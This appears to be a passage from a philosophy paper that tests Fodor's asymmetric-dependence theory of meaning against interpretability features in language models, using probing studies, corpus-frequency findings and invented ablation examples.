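A trained network computes its activations from a passage by fixed arithmetic, so the same passage always produces the same activations. This holds even for passages nobody has written yet. But it doesn't guarantee that the feature responds to a passage because the passage is about dogs. Suppose a tester collects dog passages from a single pet owners' forum, where people begin their posts with "Hi all", and the feature fires on 95 per cent of them. The feature may be responding to the greeting. If so, a law connects greetings with firings, and the connection with dogs is only a regularity in the tester's sample. The same thing can happen on a larger scale if dogs and some other subject nearly always appear together in the training corpus.

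### The case for a lawful link

Fodor's conditions don't limit the distance between a cause and a symbol. He cared that the correlation was reliable, but it could be indirect and could run through other people's minds. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) he applied this to a well-known example of Putnam's, about people who can't tell an elm from a beech but whose word "elm" still refers to elms. Putnam explained this by deference, meaning that ordinary speakers use "elm" for whatever tree experts use it for. Fodor replied that such speakers use the experts as instruments. Someone who asks a botanist about a tree has found a reliable way for elms to cause thoughts about elms.

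The botanist's thoughts help connect elms with the speaker's symbol, but Fodor's theory has no condition about those thoughts. The botanist therefore differs from the teacher in Dretske's theory, whose intentions would determine what the pupil's symbol means.

If botanists can be instruments for a speaker, people who write about dogs can be instruments for a language model. But a speaker who relies on a botanist will stop calling a tree an elm when the botanist disagrees, whereas a finished network's weights stay the same whoever corrects it. The network might still follow an expert within a single passage. To test this, one could write a passage about a reddish animal that a neighbour took for a dog, then add either that a vet identified it as a fox or that a toddler did. If the dog feature's activation on later mentions of the animal fell further after the vet's verdict than after the toddler's,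 the expert's word would be influencing the network much as it influences Fodor's speaker.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that text carries an "imprint" of the world. People write to express how things are, so patterns in their writing partly follow patterns in the world. Stories, for example, tend to relate events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them of it. On this view, a language model is one more link in such a chain of testimony.

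They support this with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers train a network on the recordings of millions of people until it can predict the next few seconds of a life. This network would have far richer information than a language model, but its contact with dogs would be no more direct, since all its data would come through other people. Anyone who thinks the recordings could give the network representations of dogs therefore can't object to text merely because it is indirect. The recordings and text would still differ in how much information they carry about the world, but that is a difference of degree.

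A common complaint is that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply with an argument from history: the strings in a corpus have histories that connect them with things. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. Izzy gradually learns to send sensible messages on the screen. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that his words refer to things outside the chamber. Fodor's theory can reach the same result, because dogs could reliably cause one of Izzy's symbols to occur through the people who type to him.

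### The case against

Words often occur without the things they refer to. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers the suggestion that a model's states might correlate with words and the words with things, but calls it a significant hurdle that people talk so much about absent, past, future, possible and fictional things. Of the invented feature's 800 firings on passages about dogs, perhaps 300 are on reports of a real dog that somebody met, 250 on fiction, 150 on general advice about dogs, and 100 on passages about a dog that isn't there, as in "no dogs allowed". On these figures, fewer than half of the passages have a particular dog among their causes, as the message about the bin did.

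This does less damage to Fodor than to a philosopher who wants symbols to correlate closely with their objects. Fodor's theory allows stories and signs to set off S so long as they do so only because dogs do. Whether they meet this requirement is harder to see in a network than in a person. It is natural to say that a person follows a story about a dog by using a symbol that real dogs set off. In the network, the story and the report set off the feature through the same words, and neither seems to depend on the other. (Whether the words then displace the dogs as what the feature means is a separate question.)

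Writers are also selective, describing the dog that saved a child more often than the one that slept all afternoon, and some of them lie. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, assume for their argument that people wrote all the training text, but they acknowledge that large corpora probably contain some machine-generated text. Dogs influence that text through an earlier model's weights, and it may describe a dog that no one has ever met.

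Selectivity alone doesn't make a link accidental. A botanist who notices only tall elms can still serve as an instrument for detecting elms, though a poor one. But the law may then be narrower than its label suggests. If people mostly write about pets, the feature may fire reliably on passages about pets and poorly on passages about feral dogs, and *pet dog* would then rival *dog* as the feature's content.

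Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would plausibly become good at predicting the next word. If so, success at prediction isn't evidence that a model has any link to the world, because it may have learned only how words go together.

This argument seems right about prediction, but a real corpus depends on facts about the world, and that matters for Fodor's theory. If dogs had six legs, people would have written that they have six legs, and the corpus would be different. Grindrod's corpus is in a language that isn't about anything, so no change to dogs would alter it. A tester who looked only inside networks trained on the two corpora might find the same kinds of structure in both, so the evidence for condition 1 has to include the steps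 outside the network, from dogs to writers and from writers to text.

The objections don't show that text can't supply lawful links, since Condition 1 is undemanding and people write about dogs for reasons that have to do with dogs. But the law might connect the feature with something narrower than dogs, or with something merely mentioned alongside them, and a tester has to settle this separately for each feature.

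### Inherited reference and a model's own dispositions

Much of the debate about meaning in language models is not about the lawful links that Fodor's theory needs. Mandelkern and Linzen begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke, who has just read this claim, texts the same sentence. The claim is false, because Gödel proved the result, and it is all Luke knows of Peano. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing.

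Luke's beliefs can't explain why his word refers to Peano, since they fit Gödel better. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Putnam and Saul Kripke, argue that it refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence would refer to Peano too if it belonged to that community, but they leave open whether it does. One doubt is that speaking a language may require at least an implicit intention to use its words as others do, and it isn't clear whether a model can have one.

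Lederman and Mahowald show that reference depends little on what happens inside the machine. If a page from a biography goes through a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative reference. They extend it to new sentences by imagining a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the names still refer to people and the sentence keeps the grammar of the original.

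Inherited reference of this kind doesn't supply the dependencies that Fodor's theory requires. The photocopier's "Shakespeare" refers, but the photocopier contains no symbol that Shakespeare triggers and that other people trigger only because he does. Inherited reference belongs to words, and an autoencoder feature isn't a word in any community's language, so it has no earlier use to inherit reference from. Someone could consistently hold that a model's printed word "dog" refers to dogs and that none of its features does. Grindrod takes a similar view, arguing that models don't meet the conditions philosophers have set for mental states to have meaning, but that they use words meaningfully because the language already existed.

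In Putnam's thought experiment, the rivers of Twin Earth, a planet otherwise exactly like ours, contain XYZ instead of water. Suppose engineers on each planet train a model from the same starting weights on word-for-word the same corpus. The trained networks are identical, so they respond in the same way to any passage. But the word "water" traces back to H2O in one corpus and to XYZ in the other, and on Mandelkern and Linzen's account the models' words would inherit different references. Fodor's first three conditions can't distinguish the two models. Only the fourth, the actual-history condition, could, because no other part of his theory depends on the history of the text.

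Conversely, two models trained on one corpus from different random starting weights inherit the same words with the same histories, but one might have a dog feature that fires on foxes while the other's doesn't. Fodor's theory is about such differences, and the history of English doesn't explain them. Søgaard (2025) makes a related argument in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, that theories relying only on outside causes can't account for the influence of the random starting weights.

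Lederman and Mahowald propose the only condition in this literature that resembles one of Fodor's. It is a rough test for whether a machine's output inherits some property of its data. They ask whether the output would reliably have the property if the data had it, and would reliably lack it if the data lacked it. This test compares what one kind of machine does with different data, while Fodor's second condition compares two links to a single symbol. A model could therefore pass the test for every property of its data, and we still wouldn't know whether its fox link depends on its dog link.

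Some philosophers think a reliable causal link wouldn't be enough, even with the right history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the disjunction problem as a reason to consider what function a representation serves in the system, and adds that language models have no evolutionary history to supply that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the function in training. They argue that predicting the next word concerns only text, but that many developers then adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers, and raters judge, among other things, whether an answer is true. On their view, this gives the model a function that involves the world, so a false answer is a failure by the model's own standard.

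Søgaard thinks this leads to absurd results. Suppose one of two identical models goes through the extra training and comes out unchanged because it was already as good as the training could make it. The two would still have the same weights, but only one would have reference. Grindrod objects that the extra training contributes comparatively little to what makes models impressive, so it would be odd if meaning depended on it. Either both models meet Fodor's first three conditions or neither does, because those conditions concern only the causal links as they are now. Those who already find it strange that a copy could differ in meaning from its original will count this as an advantage of his theory.

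### How often a fact has to appear

The best evidence on how a corpus shapes what a model represents comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city or between a musician and an instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it computes the answer through many layers. For some relations a single simple formula approximates the whole computation:

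*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the list of activations for the subject, Miles Davis, in a middle layer, and *o* is the last-layer list that determines the answer. The matrix *W* and the list *b* are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the activations for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The proportion of successful edits is the formula's causality score.

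They compared these scores with the training data of three models. OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B have public training data and public checkpoints from intermediate stages of training, so they could count, at eight stages, how often the subject and object of each fact had appeared in the same stretch of text. For GPT-J, they counted over the whole corpus.

In the OLMo models, the average number of times a relation's subject-object pairs appeared together correlated strongly with the relation's causality score (*r* = 0.82). Counts of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59) correlated less strongly. Causality scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a relation reached that count early or late in training.

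These results seem to generalize beyond one sample. The researchers also trained a statistical model on OLMo to estimate from such scores how often a term had appeared in the training data, then applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus. For the objects of the relations, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for estimates based on GPT-J's confidence and accuracy and 31 per cent for guessing the average.

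But Merullo and colleagues didn't alter the counts, so the evidence is correlational. Facts that people mention often may also be simpler, or may appear in more varied sentences. Showing that frequency produces the representation would require changing how often a fact appears and retraining the model.

The study also measured frequency by counting words. The star Arcturus belongs dependably to the constellation Boötes, but people seldom write about such facts, and the names of stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. In OLMo-7B, the causality score for this relation was 44 per cent. The score depended on how often people mentioned such facts, not on how reliably stars belong to their constellations.

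OLMo-7B nevertheless gave the right constellation 84 per cent of the time when the prompt included five examples. A model can therefore have learned a fact without representing it in this simple form, so a tester who finds no feature for a rare dog breed shouldn't conclude that the breed has no lawful effect on the model. The thresholds also don't show how many passages about dogs a dog feature requires, because they are averages over whole relations and concern formulas that connect subjects with objects, not autoencoder features.

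### Places and dates

Geography allows a more direct comparison between a model and the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places and events. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes on them to predict the location or date. In the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, the predictions for names not used to train the probes closely matched the real map and the real order of events. The same directions worked for both cities and landmarks, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked location or date.

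Williams instead says that the researchers themselves trained the models on text about the dates and locations of events and landmarks, which would make the result much less surprising. However, Llama-2 is a general-purpose model that Meta trained and released, so Goldstein and Levinstein's description is more likely to be right.

The probes' predictions were accurate for names they had not been fitted on, which is consistent with a law. But nearly all of those names had probably appeared in Llama-2's training corpus. The result therefore shows that the model arranges familiar places in an orderly way, and leaves open what it would do with a town that was not in the corpus.

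Williams offers another explanation that a tester would have to rule out. A model's states may match some structure in the world only because they match a second, similar structure, such as a pattern in language. People tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so arranging towns by how often they are mentioned together would roughly produce a map. A tester could separate the two explanations by looking at places that are far apart but often mentioned together, as London and New York are in financial journalism. If the probe's errors put London too far west, and put other such pairs too close together as well, the arrangement would reflect patterns of mention rather than geography.

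### Checking a link on unlikely text

We can tell a law from a regularity of the sample by trying cases that the sample was unlikely to include. Goldstein and Levinstein report a good example, Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and editing the activations changed the network's moves in the expected way. The network also predicted the permissible moves for boards that no legal game could reach, which it couldn't have memorised from its data.

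Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran a similar test with directions. They showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with sample answers saying where the 1 was. Given examples of only some directions, such as north and east, the model could answer for the others. It could still do this when they rotated the whole grid, so that the correct answers no longer matched the ordinary use of the words. An ordinary corpus would contain little text like that, so memory is a poor explanation of the result.

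When the grids were rotated so that the examples attached the direction words to the wrong directions, GPT-3 used the words just as consistently. This suggests that the model had learned well how "north", "south", "east" and "west" relate to each other, and that the examples in the prompt connected the words to a particular grid. Goldstein and Levinstein say that several sets of things in the world can share one pattern of relations. An unusual input can therefore show that a pattern is robust without showing that it has the lawful link to one thing rather than another that Fodor's theory needs.

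A tester can apply the same idea to the dog feature by putting dogs where the corpus seldom put them. Merullo and colleagues have released a tool for counting which terms occur together in training text, so for a model with a public corpus the tester can pick a setting that almost never accompanies dogs. Suppose that parks are a common setting and submarines a rare one. The tester writes several hundred passages about dogs in each, and matching passages about some unrelated object, say a toaster. The following invented figures show how often the feature might fire if it followed dogs, and how often if it followed parks:

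| Passage | Feature follows dogs | Feature follows parks |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in a park | 92% | 92% |
| Dog in a submarine | 86% | 8% |
| Toaster in a park | 2% | 85% |
| Toaster in a submarine | 1% | 1% |

A tester who had collected only ordinary passages about dogs would have recorded 92 per cent in both cases, and collecting ten times as many wouldn't have helped. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how the feature behaves on that kind of text, but it doesn't show how the feature behaves on other kinds.

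Dogs appear in print with many things besides parks, so the tester should also remove other common companions, such as leads and vets, and vary the genre, period and language. There are always more conditions to try, so no set of passages proves that a link is a law. But the search is far easier with a network than with a person, because the tester can run any passage and start the next one with the network unchanged.

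Fodor's laws hold only when other things are equal, and a passage can be strange enough to disrupt the whole network. If the dog feature does not fire on a passage about a dog in a submarine, the tester should check whether the model still continues the story sensibly and whether features for ships and water still fire. If both are true, the dog feature's failure to fire is evidence against a lawful link with dogs in general. If the model produces nonsense, the passage was a bad test of the link.

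The fox link and the "hot dog" link need the same checks before anyone tests whether they depend on the dog link. Condition 2 is about foxes *as such*, but English writing about foxes often describes hunts with packs of hounds. Suppose that 110 of the feature's 150 firings on fox passages come from passages that also mention hounds. Dogs may well be responsible for those 110. Only the other 40 are evidence that foxes activate the feature at all, and the tester would need new fox passages without hounds to find out whether foxes do so reliably.

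## What it means to break a link, and how to score the result

Suppose a tester has chosen a feature that fires on passages about dogs and on passages about foxes, and has good evidence that both links are lawful. The next step is to break each link and see whether the other survives. Each link usually runs through several components, and the tester can break it by removing any one of them, but the choice of component can change whether the other link survives.

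A link breaks when some change to the mechanism behind it stops a kind of passage from making the feature fire. A link can survive a few passages that fail to make the feature fire, because Fodor's laws allow exceptions. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, distinguishes a law that something has interfered with from a law whose mechanism no longer exists. If a story about a dog turns into ten lines of computer code, the feature may not fire even though every connection between dogs and the feature is intact. If someone sets those connections to zero, the law is gone. Greenberg admits that he has no rigorous way to draw this line in general, but removing a component from a network clearly counts as the second case.

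### Shared and private parts of a link

*Covariance II* illustrates the difficulty with the example of a person whose symbol for mice also responds to shrews, because shrews share the mousey look that triggers it. Fodor needs it to be true of this person that shrews would stop causing the symbol if mice did, but that mice would still cause it if shrews stopped.

The two links have one step in common, from the look to the symbol, and each has a step of its own, from the animal to the look. That leaves three places where something can fail:

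| What fails | Mouse link | Shrew link |
|---|---|---|
| The look no longer sets off the symbol | Fails | Fails |
| Mice no longer have the look | Fails | Survives |
| Shrews no longer have the look | Survives | Fails |

Fodor's pattern appears only if we break the mouse link by cutting the shared step and break the shrew link by cutting the shrews' own step. If we instead broke the mouse link with a disease that changed how mice look, shrews would still set off the symbol, and Fodor's claim about mice would be false. Cummins concludes that Fodor has to judge his two claims by different rules, so together they don't describe a single relation between the links.

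Fodor wants to break the link from shrews to the symbol while leaving the link from mice intact, but this may sometimes be impossible. Perhaps shrews look so much like mice that learning about shrews only makes people unsure about both animals. Cummins suggests that even experts who can explain the difference might do no better than chance at telling the two apart by sight. In that case, anything that stops shrews from causing the symbol also stops mice from causing it.

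Greenberg raises a related objection by asking what a law needs to exist. He imagines a thinker who has a symbol for stars and regularly mistakes slow-moving comets for them. Fodor would say that we can break the star link only by changing how the thinker intends to use the symbol, and that this would break the comet link as well. Greenberg points out that we could instead change the stars, say by cooling them or surrounding them with dust clouds. That would break the star link, but slow comets would still set off the symbol because the thinker hasn't changed. Only the star link depends on the light that actual stars send us.

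From this he derives a general requirement. The comet law can depend asymmetrically on the star law only if the star law's whole mechanism is a proper part of the comet law's, meaning that the comet link uses everything the star link uses and something more. If the comet law needs only part of the star law's mechanism, it depends on that part and not on the star law, because the part could exist without the law. The requirement fails because some of the star link's mechanism is out in space, and the comet link doesn't use it.

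Fodor's dependence is synchronic, so the thinker gets no time to adjust when a link is broken. Greenberg therefore rules out the case where the stars grow dim and astronomers soon learn what stars now look like and start using the symbol for them again. This restriction is easy to forget when thinking about people, but a network with fixed weights cannot adjust.

Another objection is that dust around the stars only interferes with the star law and leaves it in force. Greenberg replies that if every change outside the thinker counted as interference, a law could hold in a world where nothing connected stars with the symbol. So some changes must remove part of the mechanism, though his argument doesn't depend on dust being one of them.

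### Judging each claim at its own closest case

A defender of Fodor can accept Cummins's table and deny that it matters. We normally judge what would have happened under a supposition by looking at the closest possible world where that supposition is true. Fodor's two claims start from different suppositions, so they can reasonably be judged at different worlds. Perhaps in the closest world where mice don't set off the symbol, the look they share with shrews no longer sets it off, while in the closest world where shrews don't, the person has learned to tell shrews from mice.

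Cummins considers a reason why breaking the shrew link would leave the mouse link intact. The connection between the mousey look and the symbol is central to how the person thinks about mice, so cutting it is a large change, whereas learning to recognise shrews is a small one. This seems plausible for shrews. But cutting that connection should then also be a larger change than altering how mice look, so in the closest world without the mouse link, shrews still set off the symbol. The theory's defender needs a further reason why the smallest change that breaks the mouse link, unlike the smallest change that breaks the shrew link, is to cut the central connection.

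Cummins says he has no knock-down rebuttal to the reply, though he wishes he did. He complains that such carefully chosen counterfactuals no longer explain anything, and that Fodor would have at best "a technically defensible equivalence" between meaning and dependence. The example of a lamp and a fridge on the same power supply supports him. The bulb blows every few weeks, the supply fails about once a year, and the fridge's motor has never failed. Suppose the closest case of a failure is the likeliest one. If the lamp went out, the bulb would have blown, and the fridge would still be running. If the fridge stopped, the supply would have failed, and the lamp would be out too. By this test the lamp depends asymmetrically on the fridge, as Fodor wants shrews to depend on mice, even though unplugging the fridge would leave the lamp on.

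The defender may object that this reasons backwards, from the fridge's stopping to its most likely cause, whereas we normally judge counterfactuals by holding the supply fixed and imagining only that the fridge stops. That seems right, but it doesn't help Fodor, because if we hold the shared step fixed and change only the mice, the shrew link survives.

Putnam also had trouble identifying the closest world. According to Fodor, pictures of cats prompt people to say "cat" only because cats do, and cats would still prompt the word if pictures didn't. But *A Theory of Reference* suggests that the closest world in which pictures don't prompt the word might be one where most people have no idea what cats look like. Cats wouldn't prompt the word there either, so the dependence would be mutual. Putnam suggests a reply for Fodor, which is that the law linking cats to the word need only hold sometimes,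 and a few biologists would presumably still recognise a cat.

Putnam thinks the word "soldier" is harder. Both real soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers prompt it, and we would expect the pretenders to keep prompting it as long as it means *soldier*. The closest world in which they don't is therefore probably one where the word refers to something else, and there real soldiers don't prompt it either. The problem would go away if people could always spot impostors, but a world like that is surely very far from ours. Putnam adds that Fodor can't choose the worlds by what a word refers to in them, because the theory has to explain reference.

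### A network with three components

The same difficulty arises in a network, where we can work it out exactly. Suppose that a feature reads three components, S, D and F, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). The feature fires when

0.7*S* + 0.5*D* + 0.4*F* ≥ 1

Passages about dogs activate S and D, and passages about foxes activate S and F. For example, S might respond to fur and four legs, D to barking, and F to dens. The table gives the total for each kind of passage when the tester removes one component by setting it to 0.

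| Component removed | Dog passages | Fox passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2, fires | 1.1, fires |
| S | 0.5, silent | 0.4, silent |
| D | 0.7, silent | 1.1, fires |
| F | 1.2, fires | 0.7, silent |

This case has the same structure as Cummins's example of mice and shrews, with S in place of the mousey look. The tester can break the dog link by removing S or D, and the fox link by removing S or F.

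The defender's reply gives us a rule, which we can call the closest-break rule. One link depends on another if the closest removal that breaks the other link breaks this one too. To apply it, we need to know which removals are closer to the network as it stands. Three components can come in six orders:

| Order, closest first | Breaks the dog link | Breaks the fox link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
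| F, S, D | S | F | Foxes depend on dogs |
| D, S, F | D | S | Dogs depend on foxes |
| S, D, F | S | S | Each depends on the other |
| S, F, D | S | S | Each depends on the other |
| D, F, S | D | F | Neither depends on the other |
| F, D, S | D | F | Neither depends on the other |

In the top row, the closest removal that stops dogs from activating the feature is S, which also stops foxes. The closest that stops foxes is F, after which dogs still activate it. This is the pattern expected if the feature means *dog*. In the next row, by the same reasoning, the feature means *fox*. When S is closest, neither animal meets condition 2, and when S is farthest, the feature looks like a case of *dog or fox*. The result changes even though the weights are identical in all six rows.

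An asymmetry appears only when S comes between D and F. A measure of closeness that treats the two private components alike will put S ahead of both or behind both, so it can never show that foxes depend on dogs. To get Fodor's result, the tester needs a measure on which removing the dogs' private component is a bigger change than removing the foxes', and removing the shared component falls in between. The measure must also be relevant to meaning without assuming that the feature means *dog*.

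### Measures of closeness

Philosophers have no agreed measure of how close two possible worlds are. On the received view, as Kment describes it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, we compare the worlds in various respects and give each respect a weight. A counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in all the closest worlds where its supposition holds. Kment asks what the weights should be, and he argues by counterexample against one prominent answer. Someone testing Fodor's theory on a trained network can at least state the respects and weights numerically, and there are several obvious candidate measures.

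The simplest measure is the size of the weight that the removal cancels. In the invented network this gives the order F (0.4), D (0.5), S (0.7), so neither link depends on the other. The measure seems reasonable, because a component with a small weight contributes little to the feature. But it covers only deleting a weight, when a smaller change might be enough to break the link.

If we allow partial changes, the result is different. Dog passages reach 1.2, which is 0.2 above the threshold, so the dog link breaks once their weights lose slightly more than 0.2 in total. Fox passages reach 1.1 and can lose only 0.1. Suppose we measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Splitting a loss evenly between two weights is then a smaller change than taking it all from one. The smallest change that breaks the dog link lowers the weights on S and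 D by slightly more than 0.1 each, and the loss on S is just enough to break the fox link too. The smallest change that breaks the fox link lowers the weights on S and F by slightly more than 0.05 each, which leaves dog passages at about 1.15, still above the threshold. So the fox link depends on the dog link, but not the other way round.

This apparent success for Fodor reverses when we swap the weights on D and F, so that foxes reach 1.2 and dogs 1.1. By the same measure, dogs now depend on foxes, though nothing else about the network has changed. The measure favours whichever animal activates the feature more strongly. As we saw, an ablation that weakens every activation can create the same illusion of dependence.

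A tester could instead measure how much a removal disturbs the rest of the network, for instance by how much worse its predictions on ordinary text become. If S also serves cats, horses and wolves, removing it does a lot of damage, so S is the farthest and there is no dependence. We can also invent a network in which this measure gives the result Fodor wants. In this network, D responds to any barking, so it matters a great deal in passages about seals and angry neighbours, while S matters less and F hardly at all. The order from nearest to farthest is then F, S, D, so foxes depend on dogs, but this is because of seals, which have nothing to do with how foxes reach the feature.

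Fodor revised his test after Boghossian objected to the earlier version. In the 1991 version, as Greenberg reports it, one law depends asymmetrically on another if, other things being equal, it would take a larger change to lose the second and keep the first than to lose the first and keep the second. In our network, removing D breaks the dog link and keeps the fox link, and removing F does the reverse. The position of S no longer matters, and the feature means *dog* whenever D is farther away than F.

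Read literally, the revised test is too easy to pass. Consider a feature that fires when 1.2*D* + 1.1*F* ≥ 1, with no shared component. Dogs activate it through *D* and foxes through *F*, and breaking either link leaves the other intact, so this is a clear case of *dog or fox*. But if removing the larger weight counts as the larger change, the test counts the fox link as dependent on the dog link. It would give the right result only if the two weights were exactly equal.

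Fodor's own example is more useful than his wording. He argues that to reach a world where people apply "water" only to H2O, we only need to make H2O and XYZ distinguishable. To reach a world where they apply it only to XYZ, we have to do that and also change how they intend to use the word. The second change includes the first, so we know it is bigger without measuring either. Removing D doesn't include removing F, so this comparison gives no result for the invented network.

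A tester could also measure closeness by how little of the thinker's past would need to be different. Cummins's story of Broomhilda suggests this would be a mistake. Her tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children learn to catch them by practising on shrews. Broomhilda has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one. Nobody would have trained her on shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she would have no connection with mice if she hadn't trained on shrews. So the two links depend on each other, yet Cummins says her symbol means *mouse*. He thinks the symbol's meaning explains why applying it to shrews is a mistake, and that Fodor has the explanation backwards. Fodor replies with the synchronic condition, which Cummins finds rather ad hoc. For a tester, though, it has the advantage of excluding history from the measure.

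Choosing the measure before the experiment would stop a tester from picking whichever one gives the expected label, but it wouldn't make the choice correct. Two testers who chose different measures in advance could run the same removals on the same network, get the same firings and reach opposite conclusions about what the feature means.

### A strict rule

We can avoid ranking the removals by using a strict rule. Under this rule, link A depends on link B if at least one removal breaks B and every removal that breaks B also breaks A. Without the first condition, every link would trivially depend on any link that no removal breaks.

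Applied to the network with S, D and F, the strict rule finds no dependence in either direction, because removing D breaks only the dog link and removing F breaks only the fox link. Treating all the removals as equally close gives the same answer, since on the received view a counterfactual has to hold in all the closest cases. In general, the strict rule finds that foxes depend on dogs exactly when the closest-break rule would find it on every possible order of the removals. If any removal broke the dog link but not the fox link, the closest-break rule would find no such dependence on an order that put that removal first.

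Some networks do satisfy the rule. In a second invented network, the feature fires when S is on. Dogs switch on S directly. Foxes switch it on through a component R, perhaps one that responds to comparisons with dogs.

| Component removed | Dog passages | Fox passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fire | Fire |
| S | Silent | Silent |
| R | Fire | Silent |

Only removing S breaks the dog link, and it breaks the fox link as well. Removing R breaks the fox link alone. So the fox link depends on the dog link and not the reverse, which favours *dog*. The strict rule agrees here with Greenberg's requirement, since the fox link uses everything that the dog link uses, and also R. The closest-break rule agrees only if removing R is closer than removing S. If removing S were closer, it would be the closest way to break either link, and the dependence would be mutual. The strict rule therefore makes it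 harder to show that the fox link depends on the dog link, but easier to show that the dog link doesn't depend on the fox link.

However, the result for the second network relies on a short list of components. Dogs might reach S through a connection C that foxes don't use. If the tester adds C to the list and then removes C from the network, dogs no longer activate the feature but foxes still do, so the dependence disappears. A tester who looked only at the layer containing R and S would report that the feature means *dog*, and one who looked a layer earlier might report that it means *dog or fox*.

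C is typical. Two kinds of passage that fire a feature must differ in some of their words, so each kind will almost always use some part of the mechanism near the input that the other doesn't. With a complete list, foxes will count as depending on dogs under the strict rule only in special cases, such as when the fox passages always mention hounds. Past the input, in the world, are the dogs themselves, which are the counterpart of Greenberg's stars. Greenberg accepts the consequence and argues that the laws governing our symbols don't generally have the dependencies Fodor's theory needs.

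A defender of Fodor could limit the list to what happens after the network has recognised an animal as dog-like, or to what the dog and fox passages could have in common. But each proposal draws the line just where it has to be for the answer to come out as *dog*, and the first also uses the notion of meaning that the theory is supposed to do without. A tester can instead report the result together with the list, as a finding about how the network's links are related from one layer onwards, though this is a weaker result than Fodor needed.

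Some links fail the test on any list. Greenberg's thinker associates Van Gogh with stars, because of his painting of the night sky, and believes that nuclear fusion happens inside stars. Thoughts of Van Gogh or of fusion therefore set off her star symbol. If her eyesight changed so that she no longer took points of light in the sky for stars, she would still think of stars when someone mentioned fusion. We can build a similar case in our three-component network by adding a component K, with a weight of 1, that passages about kennels switch on. Removing either S or D breaks the dog link, but kennel passages still fire the feature, so no order of closeness makes the kennel link depend on the dog link. On Fodor's theory, the feature then means something like *dog or kennel*. This is awkward for Fodor, who wanted his theory to allow for one thought setting off another in this way.

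### Scoring rates instead of verdicts

A feature in a real network rarely responds to every passage of a kind or to none. It fires on some proportion of them, and breaking a link lowers that proportion. Suppose that a feature fires on 92 per cent of a tester's dog passages and 30 per cent of the fox passages, and that the tester finds one removal for breaking each link. The following rates are invented:

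| | Before | After breaking the dog link | After breaking the fox link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog passages | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Fox passages | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The two links start at such different levels that it makes sense to compare proportional losses:

loss = 1 − (rate after the break) / (rate before the break)

When the dog link breaks, the feature's response to foxes falls from 0.30 to 0.04, a loss of 87 per cent. When the fox link breaks, its response to dogs falls from 0.92 to 0.88, a loss of 4 per cent. This is close to the pattern Fodor's theory predicts for a feature that means *dog*.

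The tester should first check that each break worked. Breaking the dog link removed 95 per cent of the dog firings, and breaking the fox link removed 90 per cent of the fox firings. If the dog break had removed only half of the dog firings, we could conclude very little from a modest drop in fox firings, since a complete break might have removed the rest. The feature may also fire occasionally on passages that have nothing to do with animals. If it fires on 2 per cent of passages about toasters before and after the break, only 28 points of the original fox rate were due to foxes. The dog break removed 26 of those points, a loss of 93 per cent. Sample size also matters. With only 25 dog passages, a fall from 0.92 to 0.88 is a difference of one firing, from 23 to 22.

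The tester should report both losses, not just the difference between them, which is 0.82 in this case. A difference near zero could reflect either of two opposite results: each link fails when the other is broken, or each survives without the other.

Using rates doesn't settle which break to use. Suppose the tester finds another removal that breaks the dog link just as well but leaves foxes at 0.29. The fox loss is then 3 per cent instead of 87. The fox loss also depends on the removal in the invented network with S, D and F, where removing S causes a total loss and removing D causes none. A graded version of the closest-break rule would give 87 per cent or 3 per cent, depending on which removal is closer. A graded version of the strict rule would take the smallest loss, 3 per cent. An average that counts the two removals equally gives 45 per cent, which describes neither of them. It would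 be better to publish the loss for every removal that breaks the link, so that readers can apply their own view of closeness.

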